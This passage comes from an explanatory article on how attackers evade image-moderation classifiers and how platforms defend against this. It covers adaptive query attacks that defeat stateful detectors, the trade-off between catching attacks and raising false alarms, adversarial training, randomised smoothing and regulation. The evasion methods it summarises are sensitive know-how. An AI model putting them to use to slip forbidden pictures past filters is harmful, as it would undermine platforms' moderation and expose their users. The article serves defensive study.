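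False alarms stayed below 0.1% on the four collections. On Flickr photographs sorted by subject, the rate ranged from 0.03% for flies to 1.01% for snails. These figures exclude exact duplicates, such as the 3,298 found among 80,000 pictures of toasters. A platform where people repost each other's pictures would need to handle exact copies separately. This should be safe, because an attacker learns nothing new by sending the same file twice.

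### Attacks that learn how similarity is judged

An attacker can learn from a rejection that his last query was too close to an earlier one, and from enough rejections he can work out how far apart his queries need to be. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six existing attacks to use this information and keep their queries just far enough apart. They tested the attacks on four defences: Chen's defence, Blacklight, a similar defence called PIHA that uses a perceptual hash, and a malware detector for industrial devices. On every data set tested, each defence failed against at least one attack at least 98% of the time.

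The next table shows Blacklight's results on ImageNet. The first two columns of figures come from Li and colleagues, and the last two from Feng and colleagues. SurFree is a label-only attack that searches at random instead of estimating the boundary's direction.

| Attack | Queries flagged, ordinary attack | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adapted attack | Mean queries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
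| NES, with scores | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| SurFree | 97.6% | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | 98.7% | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | 95.1% | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

An adapted version of Square Attack succeeded against Blacklight on 84% of images, with an average of only 173 queries per successful attack. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack did much worse than the other attacks, so Blacklight still offers some protection against those two, but an attacker can choose a different method.

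Feng and colleagues then tried to repair Blacklight. When they set it to reject less similar pictures too, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together didn't help much either, as the adapted Square Attack got past the pair on 95% of images. At commercial services' prices, the additional queries cost the attacker from less than $1 to about $18 per picture.

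Attackers didn't need to adapt their queries to get past Chen's defence. Newer attacks need so few queries that an ordinary Square Attack used two accounts on average and SurFree three. The fall from hundreds of accounts to two or three is partly due to an easier goal, since these attacks could produce any wrong label, while Chen's group had required a specific one.

Chen and colleagues considered whether an attacker could learn about their encoder by watching which queries led to a ban. They expected this to take thousands of accounts, since each ban reveals only a few bits. But an attacker who knows what distance is safe doesn't need to reconstruct the encoder, and he can learn that distance from Blacklight's rejections without losing an account.

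The same weakness seems to affect text. Blacklight cut the success rate of one synonym-swapping attack from 100% to 0%, but an adapted attack that inserted and removed words and spaces succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted attack changed 20% of the words on average, which may be too many to preserve the message.

### Catching more attacks means more false alarms

A defender could require a larger distance between queries, but would then also flag pictures from ordinary users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tried to prove how severe this trade-off must be. They consider a detector that flags two pictures if their features lie within a distance τ. Its feature extractor multiplies distances between pictures by a factor between K_L and K_U. The attacker adds random noise δ, with standard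 deviation β, to each of the picture's d values.

If two natural pictures are M apart on average, at least a share 1 − K_U·M/τ of all pairs must lie within τ of each other in feature space. A defender who tolerates a false-alarm rate of α per pair therefore can't set τ above K_U·M/(1 − α). Noise larger than τ/K_L always escapes, so

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α) ).

The limit on detection rises with the permitted false-alarm rate and falls as the attacker adds more noise, but it is very loose. Two unrelated 224-by-224 pictures with evenly spread values are about 158 apart in L2 distance, whereas noise with β = 0.01 moves a picture by only about 3.9. Since K_U/K_L is never below 1, the theorem would allow a defence to catch practically all such noise with no false alarms. The theorem shows the direction of the trade-off, but not how severe it is for the noise that attackers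 use.

In the same paper, Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA, using up to a million pictures from each of two collections to count false alarms. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and this trade-off worsened as the noise increased. On ImageNet, both defences did poorly once the noise level β exceeded 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps. More noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, because the queries are more widely scattered, which helps explain why some adapted attacks need so many queries.

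The false-alarm rate in the theorem applies to one pair of pictures, but a service with a shared history compares each upload with many stored pictures. With 10 million stored pictures, it would need a rate of about one in 10 billion per pair to keep false alarms at 0.1% of uploads. If it compared each upload only with the 100 pictures stored for one account, it would need a rate of one in 100,000. Pooling everyone's queries lets the service catch an attacker who switches accounts, but it requires a similarity test with a far lower false-alarm rate.

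### When most flags are wrong

As with chatbot filters, false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 100 come from attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attack queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 99 attack queries and about 10,000 innocent ones. The share of flags that are correct is

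99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.98%.

If the service banned an account for every flag, it would ban roughly 100 innocent users for each attack query it caught. Even with a false-alarm rate 100 times lower, only about half of the flags would be correct.

The service can do much better by judging several queries together. Suppose the attacker sends all 100 queries from one account in a day, each innocent account also sends 100 queries a day, and the service acts only when an account gets five flags in a day. The attacker's account would get about 99 flags. If false alarms are independent, an innocent account has about a 0.000007% chance of reaching five flags on a given day, so among 100,000 such accounts the service would wrongly act against one roughly every five months.

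A service that looks at sequences of queries can also use weaker evidence. It could loosen the similarity test so that it flags half of a careful attacker's queries and 2% of everyone else's, then act after 15 flags. Over 100 queries, the attacker would collect about 50 flags, while an innocent user would expect two and would almost never reach 15. The service could therefore detect a search even if its queries were spaced to avoid a single strict test.

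In practice, false alarms come in clusters. Someone who uploads video frames or nearly identical photographs could be flagged 15 times in a minute. Li and colleagues found that a common perceptual hash wrongly flagged 67% of the pictures in their video data. A service would need other signs of a search, such as whether the user keeps changing the pictures in response to its decisions.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the earlier ones it resembles and examines the resulting history. *AdvQDet* (2024) focuses on the similarity test, training an image encoder to give the queries of one attack similar encodings. A better encoder could be combined with analysis of the query history, which is useful only if the encoder finds enough of the links. Both designs came after Feng's attacks, so the failures of the four earlier defences don't show how well these two resist attack.

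### Searches too short to notice

All these defences depend on a search taking many similar queries. DPAttack, the label-only attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, needed only about 20 on several commercial labelling services. Chen's detector can't flag anything before the fifty-first query, so it would miss such a search. Lowering the number of neighbours would make it react sooner, but Chen and colleagues chose 50 because with fewer they needed a stricter definition of similarity to avoid false alarms.

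Blacklight needs only one earlier query for comparison, so it can detect even a short search. But a short search has fewer pairs of queries that could match. Twenty queries form 190 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. If each pair had a one in 10,000 chance of looking too similar, the short search would have about a 2% chance of any match, while the long one would produce about 5,000 matches.

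Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected 0% of attacks by a version of DPAttack that adds random noise to its queries. The bins probably explain this. For large photographs, Blacklight uses windows of 50 values, and moving every value by one brightness step would leave only about 36% of the windows unchanged. About 18 of the 50 hashes would then match, fewer than the 26 needed for a rejection. A search that makes big changes and needs few answers can tolerate this much noise, but an attack that has to measure tiny differences may not be able to.

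Short searches also make it practical for an attacker to wait until the service deletes its history of past queries before sending each new one. Blacklight deletes its history every day or two to save space. According to Feng and colleagues, its designers calculated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited this way. At one query a day, a search of 20 queries would take less than three weeks.

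An attacker who works out the change on a surrogate model may send the target only one picture, so the service has no search to detect. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a classifier trained to resist such transferred changes. Their defence also can't stop someone who submits unrelated pictures until the filter misjudges one.

### What to keep and how to respond

A longer history catches slower searches, but it requires the service to keep a record of what its users send. Chen and colleagues point out that storing whole pictures for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Their encodings take up much less space, about 5.5 gigabytes for 10.8 million queries, but they aren't anonymous. Kim and colleagues turned face embeddings back into pictures, and a similar method might recover the outline of an image from its encoding. Blacklight's salted hashes reveal less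 because they are hard to reverse, although someone with the salt could still check whether a particular picture is in the store.

Companies could share query histories to catch an attacker who moves between them. A moderation supplier could already do this because it sees queries from many platforms. But dozens of its customers may send it the same news photograph or meme on the same day, so repeated images don't necessarily indicate an attack. Pooling customers' records would also expose users of one platform to mistakes or leaks involving another.

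Bans hinder attackers, but they also shut out every user whom the detector wrongly flags. A service can delay a ban so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. Li and colleagues chose to reject single queries instead, partly because an innocent user then loses only one answer. But an immediate rejection gives the attacker the information that Feng's method exploits.

Feng and colleagues considered having the service return random answers to suspicious queries, which would make it harder for an attacker to learn the rules. They warn that the attacker could still recognise the randomness from the pattern of answers, and that a random answer might itself be the mistake he wants. For example, if he sends a forbidden picture twice and the filter randomly answers "allowed" the second time, the picture gets through without a perturbation.

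A filter could avoid that mistake by answering "blocked" to every suspicious query. The attacker couldn't immediately tell whether his picture was blocked for its content or for resembling an earlier query, though he could find out by testing pictures he knows to be harmless. The filter would also block the finished picture if it resembled an earlier query still in the history. But innocent users who upload two similar photographs would be told that the second one breaks the rules, so the service would need to give them a quick way to appeal.

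## Can the filter itself be made harder to fool?

A twenty-query search can end before a stateful defence detects it, and an attacker with a good surrogate may send only one picture. To stop these attackers, the filter has to classify the altered picture correctly. The most common method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and gives it the correct labels for the altered inputs.

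### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average error on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training first lets an attacker make each error as large as he can:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

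For a filter that computes a weighted sum, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, a drop of 2.36 in the first example of such a filter. Training must therefore push the scores of forbidden pictures at least 2.36 above the threshold, or shrink the weights so that an attacker can lower the scores by less.

Shrinking the weights makes the filter less accurate on ordinary pictures. Suppose an input averages 0.51 in forbidden pictures and 0.49 in allowed ones. This difference is a weak clue, but combining thousands of such clues improves accuracy. An attacker who can change the input by 4/255, or about 0.016, can lower it from 0.51 to 0.494. That is closer to the average for allowed pictures, so the input becomes evidence for the wrong class. Adversarial training teaches the filter to ignore such inputs, so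 it loses the information they provide about ordinary pictures too.

Developers approximate the worst change with projected gradient descent, because no formula gives it for a neural network. The method takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step it cuts off anything beyond ε. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four ImageNet models trained with three such steps per update. Each step takes about as much computation as the update itself, so this training takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. Three of the four models went through the training pictures 300 times.

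### How much robustness it buys

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly after the attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark. The attack success rates are calculated from the two accuracies before them.

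| Benchmark and limit | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 20% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% | 91.00% |

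(CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.)

Attacks with this much access fool an ordinary network on nearly every picture, so 21% is a large improvement. All four models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies an already trained network. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and there may be better ones that nobody has submitted.

The last column makes the accuracy lost to robustness look larger than it is, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The ordinary models there used an older training recipe, so the real difference may be somewhat larger. It is hard to predict from this how much accuracy a nudity filter would lose, since it has far fewer classes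 to tell apart.

Progress has been slow and has taken a lot of computing power. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 44% to 71% in six years, and that the best models were often very large ones from industrial laboratories. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% and estimated that accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits, which means that part of the models' remaining error comes from the test itself.

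The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. DPAttack still fooled a robust network on nearly half of the pictures, using an L-infinity limit about three times the leaderboard's limit for ImageNet. According to *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, adversarial fine-tuning made networks better at handling changes in structure but not in colour. A nudity filter trained this way might resist faint noise but still pass a colour-inverted picture.

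### When the attacker works on a different model

AutoAttack has full access to the model, which few real attackers have. Marchiori and colleagues asked whether adversarial training still pays off when the attacker works on a surrogate with different training data, a different architecture or a different class balance. They trained 240 models, using ordinary training and nine defensive methods, and tested 13 attacks. They measured the benefit as

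mitigation = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before.

If training lowers an attack's success rate from 80% to 20%, the mitigation is 75%. If the rate rises from 2% to 3%, the mitigation is −50%.

The best method generated new attacks during training and gradually made them stronger. It often cut the success of the strongest attacks by more than 60%, and by up to 96.69% on the bicycle-or-motorbike task. Eight of the nine methods hardly changed accuracy on unaltered pictures, which looks much better than Bunzel's figures. However, the training was milder than the min-max formula requires, because only a fifth of each training set consisted of altered pictures and most methods prepared those in advance instead of attacking the model as it learned.

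The defended model was easier to fool than the ordinary one in 20.53% of the tests. About 81% of these failures occurred when the surrogate and the target had different architectures, although such pairs made up only two-thirds of the tests. So the defence backfired in roughly one in four tests with different architectures and one in nine with the same architecture.

These failures are less alarming than they sound, because in 73% of them the attack had succeeded at most a fifth of the time against the ordinary model. Adversarial training seldom backfired against strong attacks. For an operator, the absolute success rate matters more than the mitigation score, so a rise in attack success from 2% to 3% may be acceptable if the same training stops most of the dangerous attacks. But the attackers in this test prepared their pictures on undefended surrogates, and someone who knew about the defence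 could use a defended one instead. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* found a similar pattern, in which adversarial training had limited benefits when the attacker's and defender's data differed, and in some cases made matters worse.

### A guarantee from random noise

A filter that survives AutoAttack may still be fooled by a change the attack didn't find. Randomised smoothing can prove that no such change exists among small L2 changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the method. The service makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs an ordinary classifier on them all. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer.

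Suppose the classifier answers A on a share p_A of the noisy copies, and the next most common answer, B, on a share p_B. The attacker now shifts the picture by δ, whose L2 size is r. The proof finds the largest r for which A must still win, whatever the classifier looks like inside:

1. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r in one direction. Only each copy's position along that direction matters, and measured in units of σ it follows a standard normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the probability that such a variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.
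2. The classifier most favourable to the attacker answers A on all the copies up to the point Φ⁻¹(p_A) and something else beyond it, so that the shift carries copies out of A's region as fast as possible. After the shift, A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
3. In the same worst case, the region for B lies at the far end and gains copies as fast as possible. Its share becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).
4. A stays ahead while Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ.

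Solving for r gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is about 1.16. No L2 change smaller than that can alter the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these shares alone.

An L2 size of 1.16 is small for a photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, it allows a change of about 0.003 to each, which is less than one brightness step. Changing every input by 4/255 gives a size of 6.1, and changing every input by 0.5 gives about 194. Inverting the colours of a picture whose values are evenly spread gives about 224. The guarantee is sound but does not cover inversion, rotation or a sticker. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* describes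 later versions for other kinds of change and several negative results about the method.

The next table shows how many ImageNet photographs the smoothed classifier both labeled correctly and certified at each radius, using the best σ for that radius.

| Certified L2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct, with or without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
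| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The service can only estimate p_A. Cohen's group used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds on one graphics card, and accepted a 0.1% risk of a wrong certificate. With only 100 copies, the certificate at the same confidence reaches 1.5σ, or 0.75 in the example, if they all agree. Answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then gave no answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can push a picture towards a close vote, so a service that sends such cases to reviewers could end up with a long queue.

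A certified answer can also be wrong. If an upload passes with a radius of 1.16, the operator knows that no change smaller than that turned it from blocked to allowed, but the filter may still have misclassified it from the start.

### Hiding, rounding and randomising the answers

Many operators buy their filter and can't retrain it. The easiest thing for them to change is how much of its output they reveal. Hiding the scores gives little protection under an L-infinity limit, as the earlier comparison of attacks suggested, and more under an L2 limit. It also makes the filter less useful to honest customers, who use the scores to set their own thresholds.

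Rounded scores give an attacker less information than exact scores and more than a plain verdict. They hide small differences, as Google's likelihood levels do, but every point where the rounded number changes works like a decision boundary. If a service rounds to the nearest tenth, an attacker can run a label-only search where the score changes from 0.8 to 0.7, then at the next change, and see his progress along the way.

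The service could also add random noise to the scores. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and an attacker is comparing two versions of a picture whose true scores differ by 0.01. If he queries each version once, he gets the right order 56% of the time. To be right about 98% of the time, he has to query each version 200 times and compare the averages. He may not need that accuracy, because a search can succeed with many answers that are only slightly better than chance. If the service always adds the same noise to the same picture, he can get fresh noise by sending copies that differ by a brightness step or two.

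Noise in the filter's verdict can let forbidden pictures through. With a limit of 0.80 and the same noise, an unaltered picture with a score of 0.85 would pass 16% of the time, so it would get through after about six uploads on average. Smoothing mostly avoids this by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the picture.

Randomness has a poor record against adaptive attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making gradients hard to use, in some cases through random choices or by processing the picture first. The researchers designed attacks around each defence, for example by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. These were white-box attacks, so an attacker limited to queries would have had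 a harder time, but all nine defences had seemed to resist white-box attacks in their designers' tests.

### Undoing common changes

Some edits are exactly reversible. Inverting colours twice restores the original values, so a service that also checked the negative of every upload would catch nearly all inverted copies of pictures it already blocks. Swapping colour channels is reversible too, but greyscale, blur and noise destroy information that the service can't recover.

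To check for reordered colour channels and negatives, the service would have to judge 12 versions of every upload, because three channels can be ordered in six ways and each ordering has a negative. If each version led the filter to flag a different 0.2% of harmless pictures, the service would wrongly block 2.4% of them. Alecci and colleagues stress the imbalance between an attacker, who can apply an edit in moments with free software, and a defender, who has to pay for extra checks on everyone's pictures.

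An attacker can also switch to an edit that the service doesn't undo. A query search tests changes against the whole filter, including the extra checks, and looks for ones that survive.

### Lower thresholds and human review

An operator can lower the blocking threshold so that an attacker has to alter a picture more to get it through. In the weighted-sum example, a forbidden picture had a log-odds score of 1.2, and changing each input by 4/255 lowered the score to −1.16, or a nudity probability of 24%. The attacker needs to change each input by only about two brightness steps if the service blocks everything above 50%, and by four if it blocks everything above 24%. Most viewers still wouldn't notice a change of four steps.

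Lowering the threshold also blocks more harmless pictures. Suppose their log-odds scores are normally distributed with an average of −6 and a standard deviation of 2. At the original threshold, the filter wrongly blocks 0.135% of them, or 1,350 in a million. At the lower one, it wrongly blocks 0.78%, or about 7,800 in a million. Doubling the size of the almost invisible change an attacker needs would therefore mean nearly six times as many wrong blocks for the platform's users.

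The platform could instead send pictures that score between the two thresholds to reviewers. In this example, they would receive about 6,400 harmless pictures per million uploads, which at 30 seconds each would take about 53 hours to review, in addition to the time spent on forbidden ones. Reviewers can recognise nudity in a picture whose pixels have changed by four steps, and waiting for their decisions slows an attacker's search. But an attacker who pushes the score below the lower threshold avoids review. Alecci and colleagues recommend review for uncertain or high-risk cases, but note that manual moderation is slow and inconsistent and exposes reviewers to harmful material. Checking a small random sample of pictures that passed easily would also help, because it is one of the few ways to find evasions that produced no doubtful score.

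### Layers that fail on different pictures

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of forbidden pictures, and the platform blocks whatever either one flags. If their mistakes are independent, 1% gets past both. If they miss the same pictures, 10% does, and the second filter has added nothing except its false alarms. For cases between these two, the share that gets through is

0.01 + 0.09ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the filters' mistakes. A correlation of only 0.3 raises the share to 3.7%.

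In the 2026 audit, crude noise got 45.5%, 31.7% and 30.4% of flagged pictures past the three commercial services. About 4.4% would get past all three if the failures were independent, and about 30% if they overlapped completely. Models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, which is why perturbations transfer between them, so the true figure is probably well above 4.4%.

Even if the layers make independent mistakes, they don't protect against an attacker who searches for inputs that all of them miss. The attacker can treat the layers as a single filter and keep searching until the combined verdict changes. The adapted Square Attack defeated Blacklight and PIHA this way when researchers ran them together.

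Layers help most when they use different evidence. Changing pixels doesn't make an account older or reduce the number of complaints about it, and a person reviewing the picture doesn't make the same mistakes as the network. Text normalisation and query monitoring also don't rely on the classifier's output for a single input. An attacker can get around each of these layers but has to solve separate problems to do so, some of which take money or time.

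### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control. It doesn't prescribe a perturbation size, a maximum attack success rate or a method.

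Most of the filters in the preceding examples, including those for nudity, toxicity and spam, fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The high-risk list covers uses such as remote biometric identification, recruitment and parts of policing, and a separate group covers safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A police system that searches a crowd for wanted people is on the list, but the Act exempts biometric verification that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as unlocking a phone. Age estimation is less clear, because the list includes systems that sort people by protected characteristics.

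These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage of the model's life, and it treats predictive models such as filters separately from generative ones. For evasion, it singles out three kinds of defence that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no change within a set limit alters the model's answer. Exact proofs are practical only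 for small networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the largest at about 100,000 activations, fewer than the number of inputs in one standard colour photograph.
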